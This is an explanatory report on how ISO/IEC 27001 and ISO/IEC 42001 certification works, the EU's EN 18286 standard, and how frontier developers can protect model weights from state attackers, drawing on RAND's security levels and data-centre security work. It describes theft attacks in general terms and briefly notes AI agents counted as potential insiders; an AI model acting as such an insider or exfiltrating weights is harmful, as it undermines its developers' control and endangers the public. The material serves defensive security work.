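# ISO/IEC 27001 as a model for AI governance and for security at frontier AI developers

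## How ISO/IEC 27001 works and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it runs an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, roles, risk decisions and reviews it uses to keep information confidential, accurate and available. An outside auditor can certify that system. Certification is voluntary, and ISO notes that organisations often seek it to reassure customers, partners and regulators.

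ISO/IEC 27001 matters to AI in two ways. First, a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same kind of management system to AI. Second, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI named ISO/IEC 27001 in connection with the theft of weights, so it matters what exactly a certificate shows about a company's security.

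### Origins and current edition

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard jointly. Their shared subcommittee for security and privacy, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, writes it. SC 27 began in 1990 with 18 participating members. By 2026, it had 55 participating members, 39 observers and more than 2,000 registered experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). The German standards institute, DIN, runs its secretariat.

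ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of a set of good practices written by the UK's Department of Trade and Industry, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as BS 7799 in 1995. ISO adapted the British work in 2000, according to BSI's *How the ISO/IEC 27000 standards family helps deliver best-practice information security management*. The first two editions numbered 27001 came out in 2005 and 2013, and ISO (2022) now lists both as withdrawn. The third and current edition came out on 25 October 2022. Companies with certificates to the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to move to the current one, according to IA-UK's *ISO 27001*.

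The standard has changed little since then. An amendment in February 2024 required organizations to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue for their ISMS, as quoted in CompliancePoint's *Understanding the ISO 27001 Climate Change Amendment*. A new edition of the companion overview, ISO/IEC 27000, appeared in July 2026, but the certification body DQS notes that it does not directly affect existing certificates.

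The latest ISO Survey, for 2024, counted 96,709 valid certificates covering 179,877 sites, about twice the 47,291 certificates counted for 2023. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026) explains that ISO changed its method between the two surveys, replacing voluntary returns from certification bodies with data from IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates. Some of the rise is real growth and some is better counting, but the two totals aren't enough to separate them.

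### Clauses 4 to 10

Seven clauses contain all the requirements for the management system, and an organisation that claims conformity may not leave out any of them. Their order comes from the ISO common structure, the clause order and core text that all ISO management system standards share.

Under Clause 4, on context, the organisation identifies the internal and external issues that affect its security, along with interested parties such as customers and regulators, and decides which of those parties' requirements the ISMS will address. It then sets the scope, which defines the parts of the organisation, sites and systems that the ISMS covers. It must consider where its activities depend on those of other organisations, but it chooses the scope itself. An AI company could include its customer-facing service and exclude its research computers. The certificate would then give no evidence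 about the security of the research computers, even if the model weights were stored there.

Clause 5 (leadership) requires top management to set a security policy, provide resources, and assign responsibility for keeping the ISMS in line with the standard and for reporting to top management on its performance. Clause 6 (planning) covers risk assessment and treatment, as well as security objectives, which should be measurable where practicable. Clause 7 (support) covers staff competence, awareness of the policy, communication and document control.

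Clause 8, operation, requires the organisation to carry out its risk treatment plan, control the outside services that matter to the ISMS, and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes come up. Clause 9, evaluation, requires it to measure its security performance, audit itself and report the results to top management, which must review the whole system at planned intervals. Clause 10, improvement, covers failures to meet a requirement ("nonconformities"). The organisation corrects each one, looks for the cause, checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere and later reviews whether the remedy worked.

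Almost all of these duties require the organisation to determine something, document it and act on it. The organisation has broad discretion over what it determines. ISO/IEC (2022) acknowledge this in the introduction to the current edition, which presents the standard as a way to assess an organisation's ability to meet its "own information security requirements".

### Annex A

Annex A of the standard lists 93 reference controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a locked door or a training course. The annex sorts the controls into four groups, and each group includes some that could help a company protect its model weights.

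| Group | Controls | An example that bears on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | 5.21: manage security risks in the supply chain for information technology |
| People | 8 | 6.1: check candidates' backgrounds before they join, and go on checking afterwards |
| Physical | 14 | 7.10: manage storage media from acquisition to disposal |
| Technological | 34 | 8.12: apply measures against data leakage wherever systems handle sensitive information |

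Most controls are a single sentence long, and they seldom specify how strong the measure has to be. Control 8.12, on data leakage, allows both a filter on outgoing e-mail and a hard limit on how much data can leave a computing cluster in a day, although these would stop very different thieves. Background checks under control 6.1 must be proportionate to business requirements, the classification of the information and the "perceived risks", so their extent again depends on the organisation's own judgement.

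An organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it can justify the omission, and it can add controls from any other source. Both choices depend on its risk assessment.

### How an organisation assesses, treats and accepts a risk

Clause 6 lays down the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The organisation sets its criteria, including the level of risk it is prepared to accept. Its method must give consistent, valid and comparable results when it repeats the assessment.
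2. It identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope, and names a risk owner for each, usually a manager who answers for that risk.
3. It assesses the consequences if the risk came true and the "realistic likelihood" that it will, and from these determines a level of risk.
4. It compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.
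5. It chooses a treatment for each and determines the controls it needs.
6. It compares those controls with Annex A, to make sure that it has not overlooked a necessary one.
7. It draws up the Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether they are in place, and the reason for leaving out any Annex A control.
8. It writes a risk treatment plan. The risk owners approve the plan and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are applied.

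In the rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC (2024) list several ways to treat a risk: giving up the risky activity, removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood or consequences, sharing it with someone else (through insurance, for example), and "retaining the risk by informed choice". An organisation can therefore properly decide to do nothing more about a risk, provided that it has followed its own criteria and the right person has agreed.

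That person works for the organisation, or at least answers to it, and nobody outside signs. For most companies this is reasonable enough, since a firm that loses its customer list bears much of the damage. Stolen model weights could do most of their harm to other people, but the same ISO/IEC rules associate information security risk with "harm to an organization". Laws, contracts or the company's own policy can still bring wider harms into the assessment, but the procedure does not do so by itself.

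### Two developers, one risk

An invented example shows how much depends on the criteria. Two AI developers both consider the theft of their weights by a foreign intelligence service. Both rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, a common method, though the standard does not prescribe it. Both judge the theft unlikely (2) but as damaging as anything could be (5):

risk level = likelihood × impact = 2 × 5 = 10

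The first developer accepts any risk scored up to 12, so its risk owner accepts this one, at 10, and the company adds no further protection. The second accepts risks only up to 6, so it has to treat the risk. Suppose it cuts the number of employees who can reach the weights and keeps the weights encrypted. It now rates the likelihood at 1, which gives a score of 1 × 5 = 5, and its risk owner accepts the remaining risk.

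Both companies can obtain a certificate. The standard sets no threshold of its own, so an auditor has no number to compare with the first developer's 12. But a likelihood of 2 has to be realistic, so if the company's own threat reports describe repeated attempts by foreign services, the auditor can ask how it arrived at that score. The auditor can also ask whether the company has overlooked a law or contract that requires more. If the answers are satisfactory, the auditor has to accept the 12.

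An organisation has nearly as much freedom in choosing its scores as in setting its threshold. If the second developer had rated the likelihood at 1 from the start, its score would have been 5 without buying or changing anything. The requirement that results be comparable applies to repeated assessments by one organisation, so a score of 10 at one company may not mean the same as a 10 at another.

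### How certification works

Certification bodies issue certificates; ISO itself does not certify anyone (ISO, 2017). National accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent and impartial. Since 1 January 2026, a single international organisation for accreditation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has been at the top of this chain. It took over the role of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds rules for the ISMS.

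The first audit has two stages, according to the accreditation body IAS's training slides, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021). In stage 1 the auditors read the documentation, review the scope and sites, and check whether the organisation is ready, including whether it plans and performs its internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2 they visit to check whether the system works in practice, by interviewing staff, watching processes and reading records. They are not allowed to suggest how to fix the faults they find.

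Someone other than the auditors then decides whether to certify the organisation. Before that decision, the organisation must have corrected any major nonconformities, but it only needs a plan for correcting minor ones. If the certification body cannot verify the corrections to major nonconformities within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first time within twelve months of the decision, and in the third year they do a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Some certification bodies have tried issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients pay for the next audit. European Accreditation (2026) ruled that a certificate must still show the three-year cycle.

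Auditors check only a sample of the evidence. Where several sites do the same kind of work, they may visit only some of them, and within a site they look at a selection of records, such as a few dozen access approvals out of several thousand. Each audit report must include a disclaimer that the audit was based on sampling. IAS does not include simulated attacks in its list of audit methods, although the list is open-ended and auditors can do some technical testing. ISO/IEC 27006-1 gives guidance on which Annex A controls they might check by testing a system or by visual inspection.

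In CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024), Steve Watkins, a co-editor of those rules, says audits focus on the boundary of the ISMS, the risk assessment, and how a decision about a risk leads to the treatment plan and the Statement of Applicability. A company that bought its policies off the shelf and never looked at them again should have trouble passing. But auditors are checking whether the company's decisions are consistent with each other and whether it carries them out, and the first developer's decisions are very consistent.

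Watkins also writes that a certificate may refer to controls from outside Annex A, but must not imply that the organisation conforms to the outside source. For example, a developer could adopt measures from the security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research institute, has drawn up, and list them in its Statement of Applicability. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not be evidence that it had reached a given level.

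### What outsiders can see

Very little of this becomes public. A Philippine accreditation body has turned the disclosure rules into questions for certification bodies in its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). The certificate must give the organisation's name and location, the dates, the edition of the standard, the scope and the certification body. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers, though in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons, a client can have this information restricted. The rest is confidential unless the client publishes it. That includes the audit report, the nonconformities and whatever the auditors learned about the company's risk criteria.

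For example, TÜV SÜD (2025) certified DIN, the institute that runs SC 27's secretariat, in August 2025. The certificate's one-sentence scope covers developing, operating and supporting digital platforms for services that help manage national and international standards. The certificate refers to a Statement of Applicability and is valid until August 2028. It shows that DIN has an ISMS for these platforms and passed an audit, but not which risks DIN accepted or at what threshold. The same would be true of the two developers' certificates, which could be identical except for the names and dates.

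A customer with enough bargaining power can ask to see the Statement of Applicability, and probably should. Others have to take the certificate as a signal. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 across 128 countries between 2006 and 2017 and concluded that organisations may use it as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. The certificate distinguishes companies that have submitted a management system to regular outside audits from those that have not, but it doesn't show whether a company accepts a risk scored 10.

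Two other documents often come up alongside ISO/IEC 27001, and both go into more detail about controls. SOC 2, common in the United States, is an auditor's report on a service company's security controls. The fuller version, Type 2, describes how the auditor tested each control over a period of months and what the tests found. Companies usually share the report only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. It is far longer and more specific than Annex A and includes ready-made selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but it has no certificate of its own.

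## ISO/IEC 42001: the same kind of management system applied to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it runs an AI management system (AIMS), the counterpart of the ISMS, and an outside body can certify the AIMS. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 under the title *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services, so a bank that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model can both hold certificates.

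### How far ISO/IEC 27001 is the template

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 have almost the same table of contents, mostly because both follow the ISO common structure. ISO 9001, on quality, has the same seven clauses from context to improvement. A different subcommittee, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and it would have started from that common text even if ISO/IEC 27001 had not existed.

ISO/IEC 42001 resembles ISO/IEC 27001 more closely in how an organisation chooses its controls. Both standards pair an Annex A of controls with a Statement of Applicability, and ISO 9001 has neither. It is therefore fair to call ISO/IEC 27001 a template for how ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk, but calling it a template for the rest of the standard would exaggerate the similarity.

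| Clause | What both standards require | What ISO/IEC 42001 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Identify issues and interested parties; set the scope | The organisation must consider what its AI systems are for and determine its own role, such as developer, provider or customer |
| 5 Leadership | Policy, resources, responsibilities | The policy is about AI |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria; assess and treat risks; compare controls with Annex A | Risk assessment extends to individuals and societies; the impact assessment is new |
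| 7 Support | Competence, awareness, communication, documents | Nothing of substance |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans; repeat the risk assessment | The organisation must repeat the impact assessment too |
| 9 Evaluation | Measurement, internal audit, management review | Nothing of substance |
| 10 Improvement | Correct faults and their causes | Nothing of substance |

Some of the smaller changes loosen the requirements. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to consider its dependencies on other organisations when it sets the scope. The matching clause of ISO/IEC 42001 omits this, which is odd because many AI companies build on someone else's model. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires the Statement of Applicability to show whether each control is in place, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires only the necessary controls and the justifications.

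Other changes add to what the organisation must do. It must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", although it decides what is appropriate. It must also consider the guidance on implementing controls in Annex B, which takes up 25 of the standard's 51 pages. For information security, similar guidance is in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27002.

### The AI system impact assessment

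The main addition is the AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation then considers the results in its risk assessment.

The risk assessment is also broader than in ISO/IEC 27001. For each risk, the organisation must assess the potential consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies". This partly closes the gap ISO/IEC 27001 leaves over stolen model weights. A developer that lists theft of its weights as an AI risk must consider how a thief might use the model to harm others, as well as what the company would lose.

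An organisation still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires "the designated management" to approve the residual risk, so the person who signs still works for the company. The standard doesn't set a level of harm at which an organisation must withdraw a system, or require it to publish the impact assessment.

### The 38 controls

Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, far fewer controls than in ISO/IEC 27001.

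| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the computing resources a system uses |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system, and against what criteria |
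| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Make sure a system is used as intended |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between supplier, developer and customer |

As in ISO/IEC 27001, the controls specify what an organisation must address but not how strong its measures must be. For example, an organisation has to define how it will test a system, but the control doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

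None of the control groups in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 covers security. The standard takes its definition of information security from the ISO/IEC 27000 family and lists security among the concerns that an organisation's processes should manage. Annex B mentions model stealing as a threat to consider while a system is in operation. But Annex A has no equivalent of the ISO/IEC 27001 controls on background checks, storage media or data leakage. A developer that wants a certificate relevant to protecting its model weights therefore needs ISO/IEC 27001. The two standards share a structure, so it is fairly easy to run both management systems together.

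### A hiring model, from assessment to audit

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It first determines its role, which is that of provider. Employers are its customers, and the applicants are what the standard calls "AI subjects", people the system affects even if they never chose to use it.

The impact assessment starts with those applicants. The company trained the model on past hiring decisions and suspects that it marks people down for career breaks. An individual could lose an interview, and women who have taken time off to raise children would be affected more than most groups. If many employers buy the same software, the same people could be shut out of a whole industry. Misuse is also foreseeable, because the company sells the ranking as an aid to recruiters but a busy employer may simply reject everyone below a certain score.

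For the risk assessment, the company tests the model on 2,000 old applications. The model recommends 30% of the applicants without a career break (480 of 1,600) and 18% of those with one (72 of 400).

selection ratio = 18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

The company has set 0.8 as the lowest ratio it will accept, based on a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot possible discrimination. The model falls below that, so the company has to treat the risk. It retrains the model without information about gaps in employment, and writes instructions telling employers not to reject anyone on the score alone. On a second test, the model recommends 100 of the 400 applicants with a break, or 25%, and still recommends 30% of the others, which raises the ratio to about 0.83. The company records the controls it relied on, including those on data, testing and information for users, in its Statement of Applicability, and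 the designated managers accept the remaining risk.

An auditor can then ask to see the criterion, both test results, the instructions to employers and the managers' approval. If the company never considered applicants, the auditor should record a nonconformity. This is an improvement over ISO/IEC 27001, under which an audit would have checked whether the applicants' data was secure.

But if the company had set its criterion at 0.5, the original model would have passed at 0.6 without retraining. As with the two AI developers' thresholds for theft, the auditor would have to accept that criterion unless the law required a stricter one.

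Auditing such a company well requires some knowledge of AI. An auditor who can judge how a firm manages its passwords may not know whether 2,000 old applications make a sensible test. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, therefore sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know. It is the counterpart of ISO/IEC 27006-1, and the audit cycle is the same as for an ISMS.

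### Certificates at frontier developers

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. The announcement came about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the first audit took place before the specialised rules for certification bodies were final.

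The announcement refers to "our AI management system" but doesn't give the certificate's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register entry of October 2025, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, doesn't give it either. An outsider therefore can't tell from these sources whether the certificate covers the training of new models and the handling of unreleased weights, or only the products that customers use. The place to check is the scope statement on the certificate itself, which Anthropic made available through its online Trust Center.

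The scope of Microsoft's certificate is clearer because the company named the products it covers. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are customer products, so the certificate is not evidence of how Microsoft manages the training of its own models.

These announcements can suggest more than an audit establishes. Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its framework. An audit can confirm that a company has a testing process and follows it. It is much harder to judge whether the tests are rigorous enough for a frontier model, and the standard has no benchmark for that. Even a certificate that covered every model Anthropic trains would give little assurance that those models are protected from theft, because ISO/IEC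 42001 leaves security mostly to ISO/IEC 27001.

### A process without limits

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that it certifies a process and sets no limit on what a model may do. A developer could find that its new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, judge the risk acceptable under its own criteria, release the model and keep its certificate. The standard's introduction supports this objection, since it mentions the need for an "appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation" and leaves each organisation to decide what that balance is.

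Defenders can reply that a standard for organisations of every size and type could hardly set specific limits, since a limit that suits a hospital would make no sense for a games studio. BSI says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard helps organisations develop or use AI responsibly while meeting regulatory requirements and the expectations of interested parties. BSI sells certification, so it is not neutral, but it describes a sensible division of labour, in which the law sets the limits and the management system makes sure that someone in the company knows about them and acts on them.

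That works for the hiring company, which is subject to discrimination law, but less well for a frontier developer, because few laws limit what a model may be capable of.

### Why the EU wrote its own standard

The European Union has had to decide whether this kind of management system meets the requirements of its AI Act. Among other duties, the Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system (Article 17). In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards to support the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 was published seven months later and might have seemed the obvious candidate.

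In May 2024 the European Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final text of the EU AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft. They also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN approved in March 2026 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in the European edition. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request to support a law, and a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

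One reason for the separate standard is that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act have different aims. An AIMS helps an organisation meet its own objectives responsibly, along with any requirements that apply to it, while the AI Act is product safety law. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, uses "quality" to mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It explicitly requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also departs from the clause order of the ISO common structure, with a clause on "product realization" and others on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex maps the draft to ISO/IEC 42001 for companies that already have an AIMS.

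The other reason is that both ISO standards let organisations choose their controls. Smith explains that a standard supporting the Act may not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions, and gives the example of selecting from a list of controls, as in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001. This freedom lets one standard fit every organisation, but it also made the standard unsuitable as proof of compliance with a law.

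According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. It is the first standard to do so under the AI Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on a harmonised standard cited in the Journal are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. For EN 18286, this compliance covers the duties in Article 17 of the Act.

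An amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the main duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). How EU standards for AI are developed is still in dispute, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

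The European route has its own weakness, because most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Smith notes that outside bodies must examine the quality management system for high-risk biometric identification, while the Act allows an internal check for most other systems. The hiring company could therefore follow EN 18286 and declare that it complies without an outside audit. The Act also does not set a minimum selection ratio for the company. However, a public authority can investigate the company and decide that a ratio of 0.5 was not good enough, which an ISO auditor could not do under ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

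EN 18286 is mainly for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, so it won't be enough for frontier developers. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

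## Model weights and state-level attackers: where certification falls short

ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company decide how much risk of theft it will accept. With model weights, that decision also affects people outside the company, and the possible thieves include foreign intelligence services. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) instead starts with who might try to steal the weights and how, then works out what a company would need to stop each kind of thief.

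RAND focused on weights because producing them accounts for so much of a model's cost. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It also listed 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. Others take years, such as training a human agent to become a strong job candidate and waiting for the company to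 hire them.

The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally assigned a defence against an attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 attacks were likely to be feasible only for the two most capable classes, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight.

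| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
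| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, or locked inside special hardware |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 has two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND describes SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

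### A limit with a number

RAND is much more specific about data leakage than Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, whose control 8.12 sets no limit. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that limits the total data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5% a year.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 GB. The limit is then 100 GB a year, and a thief would need 20 years to smuggle out a full copy. But models can still perform decently with only 4 bits for each weight. If the original uses 16 bits, a copy of 500 GB would be enough, and the thief would need only five years. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the actual size:

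2,000 GB ÷ 10 = 200 GB

5% of 200 GB = 10 GB a year

At that rate, even a 200 GB copy would take 20 years.

The 5% is only an example, and RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold more accurately. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. But an outsider can at least check whether a company stays within 10 GB a year, and can argue that the limit should be 5 GB.

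### Starting from the attacker

RAND's scale doesn't include an acceptance threshold like the invented developer's 12. It rates a company's system by whether that system would probably stop an attacker such as a foreign intelligence service.

RAND also gives a company less room to exclude systems. It considers weights in training, research, internal use, public services and on customers' premises. One of its 38 attacks is to find a less protected copy of the data. Such a copy might be on research computers outside the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

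However, RAND does not say which level a developer should reach. Someone still has to decide whether SL3 is enough for a particular model, and that person may well work for the company. The advantage is that the choice is visible. A company that says it is aiming for SL3 discloses that it doesn't expect to stop a determined state, whereas a certificate doesn't show whether the company expects to.

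RAND says many older frameworks "lay strong foundations for developing security plans", but it criticises general frameworks for moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Its example is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and the description also fits ISO/IEC 27001. RAND considers this approach reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. It becomes a problem when a theft could harm the wider public, because two companies can follow the same framework and reach very different ideas of what good security requires.

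### What the baseline is worth

Defenders of certification can point out that a sound baseline stops many common attacks, and RAND's evidence supports them. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix became available. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of basics such as prompt updates, encryption and training, and RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that modern, well-implemented foundations are important. A company with a working ISMS should have many of these basics in place. They matter even for a frontier developer, because criminals who steal weights can do as much harm as spies.

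A company's management can also choose to aim ISO/IEC 27001 at state-level attackers. It could accept only a very low risk of weight theft, adopt RAND's SL4 measures and list them in the company's Statement of Applicability. Auditors would then check whether the company carries out its plan. This would be a serious use of the standard, but companies have little incentive to do it. SL4 requires a security team with the power to overrule product managers, and much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. A competitor with laxer risk criteria could get the same certificate for far less money.

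Fixed levels can also turn security into a paperwork exercise. RAND acknowledges that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs and towards a predefined list. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company could therefore implement every SL4 measure and still have its weights stolen.

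ISO/IEC 27001 auditors would probably notice that a company had never tested its defences, but they could easily miss that the defences would fail. RAND's main safeguard against this is to have people attack the system. At SL3, an elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, and tries to break in. At SL4, the company also places software inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself out.

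Real breaches are difficult to use as evidence of how much certification helps. RAND names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. These cases show that spending does not guarantee security, but not whether certified organisations fare better than uncertified ones. A state's break-in at a certified company would prove only that certified companies can be breached, and only if the certificate covered the system the attackers entered.

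To measure the effect of certification, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without certificates, and allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. State attacks would be especially hard to count. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

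### Data centres that the standards did not foresee

Even a company that wants to defend against state attackers will find gaps in the common security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53, apply to data centres that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It finds that several of the standards' assumptions no longer hold there.

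Conventional defences inspect traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, in enormous volumes, over links that have no points at which to inspect it. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up. Stopping the cluster to investigate an alarm is also expensive, because the company loses computing time.

The networks used to manage servers are another weak point. Servers contain a small controller that lets administrators remotely restart them or update their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. An attacker who takes over the management network could spread across the whole cluster. The firmware comes from only a few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand better security.

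During training, developers save portable copies of a model, called checkpoints, so that a fault doesn't waste weeks of work. The foundation finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to these copies. It also finds that, except in classified facilities, data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from electronic equipment and that a well-equipped spy can read.

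The Foundation for American Innovation says the existing standards are not wrong or insufficient for their intended settings. The gap in ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly an omission. A developer can list its checkpoints as a risk and protect them very well, but Annex A has no control specific to checkpoints. NIST SP 800-53 also has gaps, but the foundation still recommends starting with the NIST controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a supplement that adapts a catalogue of controls to a particular setting.

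US government researchers Guo and Tomlinson (2026) reach a similar view in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-239. They find a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centres. They rank malicious firmware among the most significant threats because it runs below the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. They also count AI agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

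Guo and Tomlinson also argue that traditional audits capture a single moment, while models, data and storage in an AI data centre change continually. They recommend automated real-time logging. The company has to catch such changes itself between an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor's visits.

The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to other work. It therefore isn't a complete defence against a state, which could recruit an employee or tamper with a delivery.

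### A draft standard for SL5

The most ambitious attempt to turn RAND's scale into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the first draft of these requirements in March 2026. The task force wants frontier developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

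The draft describes its attacker in unusual detail, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The version updated in June, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in 10 families. These are not a full SL5 system, because the first version concentrates on things companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

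The controls are an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons: high-security organisations already use that catalogue and have tested it thoroughly, companies that follow it can adopt the additions easily, and an overlay shows exactly what is new. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 would be a poor base for such an overlay because its controls are too brief to show how much more SL5 requires.

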